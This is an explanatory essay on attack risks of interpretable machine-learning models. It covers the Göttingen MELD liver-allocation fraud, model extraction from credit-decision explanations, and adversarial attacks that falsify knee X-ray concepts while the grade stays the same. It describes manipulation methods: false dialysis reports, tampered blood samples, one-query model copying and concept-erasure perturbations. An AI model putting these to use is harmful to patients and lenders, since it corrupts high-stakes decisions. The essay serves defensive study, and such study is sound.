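# Security risks of interpretable machine learning in medicine and other high-stakes decisions

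## Interpretable models and the ways to attack them

An interpretable machine learning model is built so that a person can follow how it reaches an output. A nurse can add up the points in a risk score by hand, and a dermatologist can read that a program flagged a mole mainly because it estimated an irregular border. Most image classifiers are opaque, or "black boxes". A deep neural network runs a scan through millions of numerical weights, and even its designers cannot say why it classified one scan as malignant and another as benign. Many researchers recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, especially in medicine but also in lending and criminal justice, because doctors, judges and the people affected can check the reasons and dispute them.

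Attackers can study, fake or tamper with the reasons an interpretable model gives. A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone can influence it or learn from it in order to misuse it. An interpretable model has some points that an opaque model lacks, such as a published rule or a layer of named findings between the scan and the diagnosis.

### Why people recommend them

The usual way to get reasons for an opaque model's output is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. For medical images, this is mostly a saliency map, which colours the pixels that weighed most in the output. For patient records, it can be a list of factors with percentages. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives a toy example in which LIME, a popular method, attributes a kidney-failure warning 25% to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure, 15% to high creatinine,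 and so on.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), makes the best-known case against using simpler models to explain opaque ones. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model, and the opaque original would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model on some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of those cases.

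An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the COMPAS scores, then alleged that the software depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the formula would misdescribe how the scores are calculated.

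Saliency maps show which part of an image mattered but not how it mattered. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Grote describes a test in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained network with maps from one with random weights, and often found little difference. Another team later got the same result with models for medical diagnosis.

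Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the standard objection to them, and her evidence is decent for tables of meaningful measurements. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while reading the models and then repairing the data brought significant gains. On records from Broward County, Florida, a three-line rule list using age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Her case is weaker for images. Grote points out that basically all the recent breakthroughs in medical prediction came from deep learning, and he doubts that very simple models are feasible there. He instead defends neural networks with interpretable parts.

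### The reply: test it like a drug

Some philosophers think doctors shouldn't demand explanations of how models work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism. On this view, which Grote calls reliabilism, an opaque model should be tested like a medicine, in proper and preferably randomised trials, and used if patients do better. These philosophers argue that rejecting a more accurate model because nobody can interpret it would mean missed diagnoses.

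*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) describes some of that testing. One tool estimates which patients will still have symptoms after a first episode of psychosis. It reached an AUC of 0.74 on its developers' own data and 0.73 on patients from other sites. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. The small drop suggests the tool had not just picked up quirks of one clinic. Studies that test a model on both kinds of data are still fairly scarce.

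Grote objects that a model's tested accuracy transfers less well to new settings than a drug's. A change of camera or patients can greatly reduce it, even at another hospital in the same city. Poor lighting at one hospital in Thailand left a model for diabetic eye disease unable to grade many images, though it had outperformed expert ophthalmologists in development. Many models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. These models had high test accuracy, and researchers found the problem only by examining which features the predictions were based on.

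*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model but argues that they still help, much as a consultant's account of a diagnosis helps without being a record of what went on in her brain. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency overlays than with the opaque model's output alone.

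Researchers still disagree about explainable AI in medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam are sceptical in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, while Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments finds a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation, which seems a fair reading. The dispute mostly leaves out deliberate interference. A trial on ordinary scans does not measure how accurate a model is on scans that someone has doctored.

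### Four kinds of model

The oldest kind of interpretable model is the points score, in which each finding adds a whole number of points and the total corresponds to a level of risk. CHADS2, a score for people with the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A higher total means a higher risk of stroke.

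A prototype network classifies an input by how closely its parts resemble stored examples. Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues built one for mammograms in 2021, modelled on how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Grote uses it as his main example of a neural network designed to be interpretable.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a list of concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts. A concept is a named property that a person recognises, such as "bone spur". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual medical example, a model that grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from ten concepts, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space.

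An opaque model with a post-hoc explanation, such as a chest X-ray system with saliency overlays, is not interpretable in the strict sense. Clinicians still see its output with reasons attached, so it is the natural comparison for interpretable models.

Rudin describes points scores as pervasive in medicine and counts hundreds that physicians have developed. Opaque models have also reached clinics. Hatherley and colleagues report that regulatory approvals have sped up over the past five to ten years and that clinical use has grown exponentially since 2018, from a low base. Grote reports that saliency maps appear in nearly every research paper on medical images. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are still mostly confined to research. Koh and colleagues worked with stored X-rays and simulated the doctor, and Barnett's network also comes from a research study. In September 2026,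 Stan, Stiglic and Juarez were still asking, in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, what an explanation must enable a clinician or patient to understand and do. They warn that a persuasive explanation may be poor evidence that the prediction is dependable.

### Inside a concept bottleneck model

Call the input *x*, for instance the pixels of a photograph. The concept predictor *f* turns it into a short list of numbers, one for each concept: *c* = *f*(*x*). The final layer *g* turns that list into the answer: *y* = *g*(*c*). Put together, *y* = *g*(*f*(*x*)), and the image can affect the answer only by way of *c*. That restriction is the bottleneck. (Koh and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

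For example, a model could use three concepts to classify a photograph of a skin lesion. The numbers below are invented. The concept predictor rates each concept from 0 to 1, and the final layer multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. The model flags the lesion as suspicious if the total is above 3.

| Concept | Weight | Model's estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric shape | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
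| Irregular border | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Several colours | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The model flags the lesion, and the dermatologist can see that the border contributed most to the score. She looks again and finds a hair lying across the edge of a smooth mole. She sets "irregular border" to 0, the final layer recalculates, and the total falls to 1.6, which removes the flag. She doesn't need to retrain the model or edit the image. An opaque classifier with a saliency map might have highlighted the same edge, but it would not have given her a value to correct.

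To build such a model, developers need training images labeled with concepts as well as the right answer. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for units that strayed from their labels. They trained the concept predictor and the final layer in three ways. In the independent version, the final layer learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the concept predictor's estimates, including the mistakes. In the joint version, both parts learn together, and the developer chooses how much weight to give the concepts relative to the final answer.

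On 36,369 knee X-ray records, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error on a severity scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418 for the joint model and 0.441 for a standard network. On a harder task, telling 200 bird species apart, the joint model got 19.9% wrong and the standard network 17.5%. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels already on file, mostly one radiologist's reading, so the result shows how much correct edits can help but not how well a busy doctor would make them.

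Correction works only if each unit tracks the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values made the answers slightly worse, because the units no longer matched their concepts. Developers check for this by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data, but a predictor that relies on an irrelevant shortcut can pass that check.

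The bottleneck can also make a model more robust, meaning that its outputs change less when its inputs or training data are disturbed, by accident or on purpose. Koh and colleagues trained models on birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched their species, then tested them with the backgrounds shuffled. The standard network got 62.7% wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint concept model. They caution that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and the kind of change. The disturbance was also accidental, since nobody had picked the backgrounds to defeat a particular model.

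### The vocabulary of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Four of its categories matter most for interpretable models, and the skin-lesion model can illustrate all four.

NIST uses "evasion" for changing an input while the model is in use. Attackers usually do this with an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model err. This works on images because they have so many pixels that an attacker can shift each one by an unnoticeable amount, always in the direction that pushes the model's estimate the same way, and the effects add up. In the lesion example, a perturbation that the dermatologist can't see lowers "irregular border" from 0.9 to 0.4, which brings the total to 2.8 and removes the flag.

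Poisoning happens during training. An attacker adds or alters training examples, say by relabelling a batch of ragged-edged lesions as smooth, and the model learns from the false labels. The same kind of access can also let an attacker plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored lesion model might perform normally except on photographs that include a particular small mark. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this, since ordinary test images lack the mark. The attacker needs influence over both the training data and the later input, and NIST says no other attack in the literature requires both.

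In model copying, which NIST calls model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute on them, without changing the original. Besides stealing the model, the attacker can practise attacks on the copy, because perturbations that fool one model often fool another that does the same task.

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's structure and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the structure but not the weights. White-box experiments mainly test how a system holds up in the worst case, though they can look unrealistic. Black-box attacks can also work well, and according to NIST, recent methods typically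 need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Real attackers may not need such refined methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### What an interpretable model adds

All of these attacks threaten opaque models too. An interpretable model adds four points that an attacker might use.

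A published rule takes the least skill to exploit. Anyone who can read a points score has white-box knowledge of it without running a query. Companies sometimes defend secret models by arguing that people will game a rule they can see. Rudin counters that if people can game a rule, its designers probably measured the wrong thing, and that the only way to raise a well-made credit score should be to become more creditworthy.

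The concept layer reduces an image to a few numbers. In the lesion example, an attacker who sees the weights can tell that the border is the concept to target. An attacker could also misuse the correction feature, since anyone with access to that screen could clear the flag as the dermatologist did, by setting one value to 0.

Concept labels are training data that a standard classifier does not need. The knee X-ray model needed ten concept values alongside each severity grade, adding roughly 360,000 entries that someone could falsify or get wrong by accident.

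Attackers can also exploit the explanation shown to a person, such as a list of concepts, a saliency map or the matching examples that a prototype network displays. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed explainable machine learning in computer security and found that ordinary users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways, with opposite intentions. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, distinguish attacks that target the explanation itself from attacks that use it as a source of information. In the first kind, an attacker could alter a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, and a radiologist might then take a biopsy from the wrong place. In one experiment with the second kind, on recognising handwritten digits, an attacker needed 1,000 queries to build a copy of the model with 95% accuracy, but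 only 10 with gradient explanations, which show how strongly each pixel affected the output.

That last result concerns explanations of an opaque network. Pachl and colleagues, who covered the literature up to March 2024, identify models that are interpretable by design as a research gap. NIST lists explainability and adversarial robustness among the properties that trade off against each other, and it considers fully describing such trade-offs an open research problem. Actual cases are therefore needed to determine whether the published rule, the concept layer, the concept labels and the displayed explanation each give an attacker something that an opaque model would not.

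## Liver transplant scores and credit models: acting on a known rule

In the summer of 2012 the public learned that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen, Germany, had exploited a published rule to move their own patients up the waiting list for a liver. They had sent false patient data to Eurotransplant, the Dutch-based foundation that allocates donor organs across eight European countries.

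### How the MELD score ranks patients

Eurotransplant ranks most people waiting for a liver by their Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score. The score uses three blood values. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises when the liver stops clearing it, and the INR rises when blood clots too slowly. A higher score means a higher risk of dying within three months. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2017), put that risk at 1% for a score of 6 and 98% for the maximum of 40.

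The formula in force at the time was a regression with three weights and a constant:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and creatinine and bilirubin are in milligrams per decilitre. Readings below 1 count as 1, so the lowest possible score is 6 after rounding.

The German rules capped creatinine at 4.0. They also set it to 4.0, whatever the laboratory had measured, for any patient who had received dialysis twice in the week before the blood test, because dialysis removes creatinine from the blood and can give a patient whose kidneys have failed a nearly normal reading. A doctor could therefore raise a patient's score by falsely reporting dialysis, without tampering with a blood sample.

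Otto (2013), in *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin*, a lecture on breaches of the transplant rules, gives the example of a patient with a score of 23, which a report of dialysis turns into 34. The formula reproduces both numbers:

| Term | Blood value | Points without dialysis | Points with reported dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.2, or 4.0 with dialysis | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| Bilirubin | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
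| INR | 1.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Constant | | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Total | | 22.8 | 34.4 |

A patient with a creatinine of 1.0 would gain even more. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the creatinine term would rise from 0 to 9.57 × 1.386, or 13.3 points, which is more than a third of the score's range of 6 to 40.

These points mattered because Eurotransplant had to follow the ranking strictly. According to the BGH, it would have had to offer a liver to the patient with the higher score even if everyone knew that a lower-ranked patient needed it more. But patients in acute danger came first regardless of score, and about 35% of German livers went through a faster procedure in which the centres chose the recipient themselves. Eurotransplant switched to that procedure after an average of 7.4 refusals.

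Competition for the remaining livers was increasing. Germany introduced MELD in 2006, and *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival*, a study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, found that the average score at transplant there rose from 15.8 in 2005 to 20.1 in 2012.

### What the auditors found

After the news broke, two joint commissions of the German Medical Association, the hospital federation and the health insurers audited all 24 liver centres. The federal government described their method in an answer to members of parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission*, 2014). Eurotransplant supplied the data and marked every case in which a centre had reported dialysis for a patient with normal creatinine, as well as every change in blood values that had moved a score by more than five points. The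 auditors then looked for the dialysis log or the bill. If the dialysis had taken place, they checked whether the patient had needed it and counted unnecessary dialysis as a breach.

They started with transplants from 2010 and 2011 and went on to more patients and years wherever they found repeated breaches. Otto gives the final count:

| Centre | Patients checked | Patients with breaches |
|---|---|---|
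| Göttingen | 105 | 79 |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 |
| Munich, Technical University | 135 | 38 |
| Münster | 67 | 26 |
| The other 20 centres together | 610 | 77 |

Many of these breaches did not involve blood values. The *Tätigkeitsbericht 2013* of Saxony's medical chamber, the Sächsische Landesärztekammer, lists 72 cases at Leipzig, slightly fewer than Otto. In 38, the centre had reported dialysis that never took place. The other 34 concerned cancer patients with misreported tumours or people with alcohol-related liver disease who had not stayed sober for the required six months. According to the chamber, the auditors found no sign of systematic or deliberate false reporting to move patients up the waiting list at the 20 centres outside the main four.

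Falsely reporting dialysis was the simplest method, but Otto lists several that took more effort. Staff added urine to blood samples, which raises creatinine. They put extra citrate in the test tube or gave the patient an anticoagulant, both of which raise the INR. They also sent in another patient's blood or combined readings from different days.

### The acquittal and the new controls

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in eleven cases and with bodily harm resulting in death in three. They asked for eight years in prison, according to *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, an overview from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE. The regional court acquitted him in May 2015, and the BGH upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

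Nobody overturned the finding that, in six of the eight cases that reached the BGH, the surgeon had arranged for Eurotransplant to receive reports of two dialyses that had not happened. The difficulty was establishing intent, because patients with very high scores usually got several offers, so he could reasonably trust that the first person he had pushed down the list would soon get another liver. The regional court also found that his patients were in urgent danger and saw no evidence that he had taken improper payments.

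The other two cases concerned the six-month alcohol rule, and the BGH criticised the rule itself. It found no medical reason to strictly exclude patients who would die before the six months were up.

By then parliament had closed the gap in the criminal law. Since July 2013, a doctor who deliberately records or transmits false health data to favour a patient on the waiting list can go to prison for up to two years. Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2015), the German medical association's journal, reported that centres must now have several people sign off each listing. Staff and patients can report suspicions anonymously to an independent office. Since August 2012 auditors have also been allowed to arrive unannounced, although in the liver audits they generally gave a day's notice.

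The Überwachungskommission and Prüfungskommission still audit transplant programmes, and their latest annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, covers 13 liver programmes. Auditors checked 289 of 1,366 transplants, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and referred no cases of manipulation to prosecutors. But they found serious breaches of other requirements, such as checks on alcohol abstinence, and at one centre the breaches looked systematic.

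The scandal probably caused deaths beyond those on the waiting list it distorted. Organ donations in Germany fell by 12.8% in 2012, according to the Sächsische Landesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2012*, and by another 16.3% in 2013, to the lowest level since the 1990s. The chamber had no doubt that the manipulation caused the second fall.

### What the published formula contributed

False inputs would also have changed an opaque model's score. A surgeon who had never seen the formula could still guess that failing kidneys make a liver patient's case more urgent, and that reporting dialysis would raise the patient's priority.

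With the formula, a doctor can calculate how much a false entry would raise a patient's score instead of guessing. In Otto's example, dialysis adds 11.5 points. To get the same gain from the INR alone, a doctor would have to report about 5 instead of 1.8. Bilirubin has the smallest weight, so its reading would have to be 21 times as high, which any laboratory would query. The formula can also be used to work out which patients would benefit from a false report of dialysis. A patient whose creatinine is already 4.0 would gain nothing.

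Auditors can also calculate how much a false report raises a patient's score. Falsely reporting dialysis raises it most when the patient's true creatinine is normal, and Eurotransplant flagged reports of dialysis with normal creatinine for auditors. With an opaque model, the auditors would first have had to find out which false inputs raised the score.

It is hard to say how much of the fraud to blame on openness, because there was no comparable waiting list with a secret score. But all 24 centres knew the formula, and 20 of them showed no sign of systematic falsification. The lack of checks probably mattered more. The Göttingen law professor Duttge writes in *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin und die Frage nach ihrer angemessenen Sanktionierung* that nobody now seriously disputes that transparency and effective control were largely missing at the time.

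The formula would not have stayed secret anyway. It has four unknown numbers, the three weights and the constant. A centre that knew the formula used the logarithms of the three blood values could have worked out all four from the blood values and scores of four patients, or a few more to allow for rounding. Eurotransplant could also have withheld the scores from the centres, but then doctors could not have told patients where they stood on the waiting list.

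A public rule also lets outsiders find its faults. Experts told the Göttingen court that differences between laboratories' INR readings changed the score by three to five points on average and by up to twelve in some cases. They also testified that the score puts women at a disadvantage, because they tend to have less muscle and therefore lower creatinine. The strict alcohol rule has since gone. Bundesärztekammer (2017), the German Medical Association's response to the judgment, noted that centres could now list patients before the six months had passed in justified exceptions.

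So it makes sense to publish the rule and audit the data, but audits can miss some manipulation. Real dialysis sessions are logged and billed, so invented sessions were fairly easy to prove. Urine in a blood sample is harder to detect because the laboratory printout is genuine even though the value is false. The alarm for jumps of more than five points might catch some of these cases, but ordinary differences between laboratories can be just as large.

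Rudin argues that if a model can be gamed, its designers probably measured the wrong thing, which is partly true of MELD. The dialysis rule gave points for a treatment that the doctor both orders and reports, and a better-designed score might have relied less on it. But creatinine and INR are reasonable things to measure in a dying patient, and no choice of inputs stops someone from tampering with a blood sample.

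### One explanation can reveal a linear model

Lenders usually keep their credit models secret, so someone who wants to exploit one has to recover the rule first. The simplest method is the four-patient calculation for MELD, and explanations make recovering the rule much faster.

A linear model with *n* inputs computes the score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*, where the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. With plain outputs, each query gives the attacker one equation in *n* + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs *n* + 1 queries. An easy way is to set every input to zero, which gives *b*, and then switch on one input at a time. For the skin-lesion model with three concepts, this takes four queries, which return 0, 1, 3 and 2. Because *b* is 0, the last three scores are the weights.

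If a linear model also returns a gradient explanation, one query is enough to copy it. The gradient is the model's list of weights, which is the same for every input, and subtracting the weighted inputs from the score gives *b*. The number of queries saved grows with the number of inputs. A linear model that reads colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so copying it would take 150,529 queries without explanations or one with an explanation.

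The count stays the same if the model outputs a probability from a logistic curve, because the attacker can convert it back into a linear score. A model that outputs only yes or no reveals less, since each output shows just which side of the boundary an input falls on. Neural networks are also harder to copy because their gradients vary between inputs, so one explanation describes the model only near one input. This fits the experiment on handwritten digits, in which the attacker needed ten explained queries rather than one.

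### True reasons that give little away

People who are refused a loan get reasons in words, such as "income too low". *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) examines how much such reasons reveal about the lender's model. Rudin argues for interpretable models, but she and her colleagues accept that these models are easier to copy because the reasons they give are true. They worry that companies will keep using opaque models to protect their secrets.

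The models in the study are sets of rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Suppose one rule is "income under $5,000". If the lender gives this as the reason for refusing an applicant, an attacker learns that the lender would refuse everyone below that income, whatever their age, savings or job, and not just this applicant. The attacker can then skip everyone below $5,000 and next try an otherwise identical applicant with an income of $5,001, to see whether another rule applies.

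Zhong and colleagues built this attack. Their attacker changes one feature at a time to a value just outside the stated limit, starting with the features that have appeared most often in past reasons. The attacker also saves each reason. If a new applicant fits a saved reason, the copy predicts a refusal. Otherwise, it uses a model trained on the collected answers.

The defence, called Faithful Defense, adds more conditions that are true of the applicant. A 19-year-old with a low income might be told "income under $5,000 and aged 20 or under". The reason is still correct in the sense that the lender refuses everyone who fits it, but it describes a much smaller group. The program picks the extra conditions, up to three in the main experiments, that leave the fewest people from the lender's own records in the group. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but a method that adds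 one condition at a time usually takes less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier reason also fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing new.

They tested the defense on three public credit datasets, against an attacker who could make 2,000 queries. They compared it with giving the bare rule, the rule with random extra conditions, an approximate reason from the post-hoc method LIME, or no reason. On all three datasets, the defended reasons covered fewer refused applicants than the bare rule or the randomly padded one. On the FICO and German credit data, the attacker's copy also usually made more mistakes than with either of those rules, even after all 2,000 queries. Sometimes it did no better than a copy made without reasons. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset.

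LIME's reasons predicted the lender's decisions less accurately than reasons from the rule set itself. They wrongly predicted refusal for 19.8% of the applicants whom the model would accept in the FICO data, 15.7% in the German data and 3.3% in the third set. Reasons from the rule set, including the defended ones, made no such errors. But accurate reasons also help the attacker. When the attacker probed one feature at a time, the defended reasons sometimes protected the model as well as LIME's did, or better, for about the first 1,000 queries, and slightly worse after that.

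A reason is "faithful" here if everybody who meets its conditions is refused, even if some of those conditions don't matter. The 19-year-old might reasonably wait until she is 21, apply again and be refused again, because her age never affected the decision. She might also suspect age discrimination. Zhong and colleagues answer that the lender could split its income rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older without changing any decision, and the longer reason would then be an actual rule of the model. That is true, but it doesn't help her decide what to change, and they list improving one's situation among the benefits of giving reasons. They would attach a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but she still wouldn't learn that one of the reasons she got is irrelevant.

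### Using a copy, and whether to keep the rule secret

An applicant, or a broker with many clients, can test thousands of versions of an application on a copied model to find the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. For example, if the rule refuses anyone with savings under $5,000, a client with $4,800 could borrow $200 from a friend for a week and apply once. The lender would see one ordinary application. Without the copy, each attempt would have been a real application in the client's name. The surgeon in Göttingen didn't need a copy because he could run the same calculations with the published formula.

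Two thousand queries is a lot for one person to make at a bank, but it is more plausible on a website that gives instant quotes or for a group that pools its refusal letters. Lenders can limit the number of quotes and watch for runs of applications that differ in only one value.

Another option is to control who sees the explanations. Nadeem and colleagues' review of computer security points out that some systems that give explanations to network defenders also expose those explanations to attackers. A hospital can show a model's reasons only to its radiologists. A lender doesn't have that choice, because the applicant who is owed a reason may be the person trying to game the model.

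Secrecy also fails against a patient attacker. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough queries can copy a model even without explanations of its decisions, so their defence only delays copying. That delay may be worthwhile for a company whose business depends on having a better credit model than its competitors. But secrecy does little to prevent false applications, because an applicant who guesses that income counts can lie about it just as effectively when the model is secret.

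Checking the inputs works even if the rule leaks. If a lender verifies income with the employer and uses average savings over six months instead of today's balance, knowing the rule mostly helps people qualify honestly. A reasonable compromise for lenders is to keep the full model private and give refused applicants only conditions that would have changed the decision, although this reveals more than a padded explanation. The case for secrecy is much weaker for organ allocation, because Eurotransplant has no competitors to protect the formula from, and the people it ranks have good reason to ask why somebody else got the liver.

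## Knee X-rays: false findings, unchanged grade

The surgeon in Göttingen falsified data to raise his patients' scores, so auditors could look for scores that had jumped. An attacker can also falsify a model's findings without changing its score. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) did this to a concept bottleneck model that grades knee osteoarthritis, in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. They altered the X-rays by amounts meant to be invisible, which greatly changed the model's estimates of individual findings, such as bone spurs, but left the severity grade unchanged.

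### Many sets of findings, one grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. Koh and colleagues, who built the original model, merged the two mildest grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. Two of their ten concepts describe narrowing of the joint space, one on the inner side of the knee and one on the outer. Four describe bone spurs and four describe sclerosis, a hardening of the bone, because radiologists rate each of these separately on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone.

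The final layer turns these ten numbers into a single grade, so many different sets of findings lead to the same grade. A knee with large spurs and slight narrowing can come out level with a knee that has small spurs and more narrowing. The attacker exploits this freedom. If *f* is the concept predictor and *g* the final layer, the attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* that makes the difference between *f*(*x* + *δ*) and *f*(*x*) as large as possible, under two conditions:

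- *g*(*f*(*x* + *δ*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), so the answer stays the same
- no pixel changes by more than a small limit

The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the targeted concept, shifts every pixel slightly in the useful direction, and repeats this up to several thousand times. The search stops if the answer changes or a pixel reaches the limit. This is a white-box attack because it requires the model's weights.

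Concept predictors don't use only the relevant part of an image, which probably helps the attacker. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Raman and colleagues masked the part of a picture that contained a concept, and the models still produced values for that concept. If an estimate of bone spurs depends on pixels all over the X-ray, an attacker can raise it without drawing anything that resembles a spur.

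### Removing findings, adding findings, or both

Sinha and colleagues built three attacks. Erasure removes a concept the model had detected, introduction adds concepts it had not detected, and confounding does both. The skin-lesion model from the first section, again with invented numbers, shows how each attack can leave the answer unchanged. It flags a lesion if the weighted total is above 3. Suppose the border really is irregular this time and a concept counts as present if its score is at least 0.5.

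| Concept | Weight | Before | Removing | Adding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric shape | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Irregular border | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Several colours | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | | 4.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The model flags the lesion in every column. After the removal attack, "several colours" no longer appears in the list of reasons. After the combined attack, the list includes an asymmetric shape that the lesion doesn't have and omits its irregular border.

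A hospital that audits a knee model only by comparing the model's grades with its radiologists' grades would count every successfully attacked X-ray as correct. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, include this case in their theoretical list of attacks on systems that show people their reasons. The classification is right, but the explanation differs from the one a human expert would give.

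### How often the attacks worked

Sinha and colleagues tested the attacks on knee X-rays, on images of the 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues had also used, and on handwritten digits. They drew 500 random test images from each set. In the removal attack they targeted every concept in turn, so the success rates are shares of concepts, not images.

On knee X-rays, the removal attack succeeded for 62% of concepts with joint training and 54% with sequential training. The rate was also 54% with a hybrid method, in which the concept predictor trains alone for the first half of training and both parts of the model train together for the second.

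They also ran an ordinary attack aimed at the answer, which flipped 0% of the knee concepts. That figure counts flipped concepts, not changed grades, so the attack may still have succeeded. The concepts hardly change unless an attack targets them, so a developer who tests a model only with ordinary attacks could easily miss the weakness.

Every knee has some value for all ten concepts, with no clear line between present and absent, so "removal" is a loose term here. Sinha and colleagues counted a concept as flipped if its value moved by more than 2 in either direction. Koh and colleagues had rescaled each concept by its standard deviation, so the threshold is probably two standard deviations. That is a large shift, more than three times the joint model's typical error on a concept, which was 0.58. Sinha and colleagues chose the threshold because they believed such a shift could alter a diagnosis,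 but they did not ask clinicians. A lower threshold would have produced higher success rates.

For the same reason, they did not run the adding attack on knees. On digits, it added 114% as many false concepts as the joint model had originally listed. That is only a few per digit, because a digit has only two or three true concepts, such as "is a 4" and "has a straight line". On birds, the attack added 33% as many concepts and left 92% of the original ones in place. The combined attack did more damage on birds, where only 20% of the concepts in either the old or the new list were in both.

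Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, and suggest that it ties the concepts to the answer by chance correlations. The removal results fit this, but the combined attack on knee X-rays moved the average concept less in the joint model (0.57) than in the sequential one (1.06). So a developer can't count on sequential training for protection.

The researchers skipped images for which the model got the answer wrong, as well as knees with a typical concept error of 0.6 or more. That cutoff is barely above the joint model's average error, so it may have excluded many X-rays, but they don't report how many. The exclusion is reasonable for an attack study, since a finding that was already wrong is little evidence of what an attacker can do, but it means the 62% applies to knees on which the model performs well.

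The grade is also less fixed than the formula suggests. The knee model outputs a number on a continuous scale, and the attack penalises changes in that number but doesn't prevent them. The results don't include how much the grades changed.

### Training on doctored X-rays

To defend the model, Sinha and colleagues used adversarial training. In each round, the training program alters the images within a small limit to maximize the concept predictor's errors, then trains the model on the altered images with the correct concept labels. They argue that attacks succeed because the training images show too few variations of each concept. A few hundred photographs of black-winged birds leave out most combinations of size, shape and lighting, and an attacker can search the missing combinations for images that fool the model.

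| Training | Knee concepts flipped | Average shift, combined attack | Typical grade error, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 62% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Sequential | 54% | 1.06 | 0.41 |
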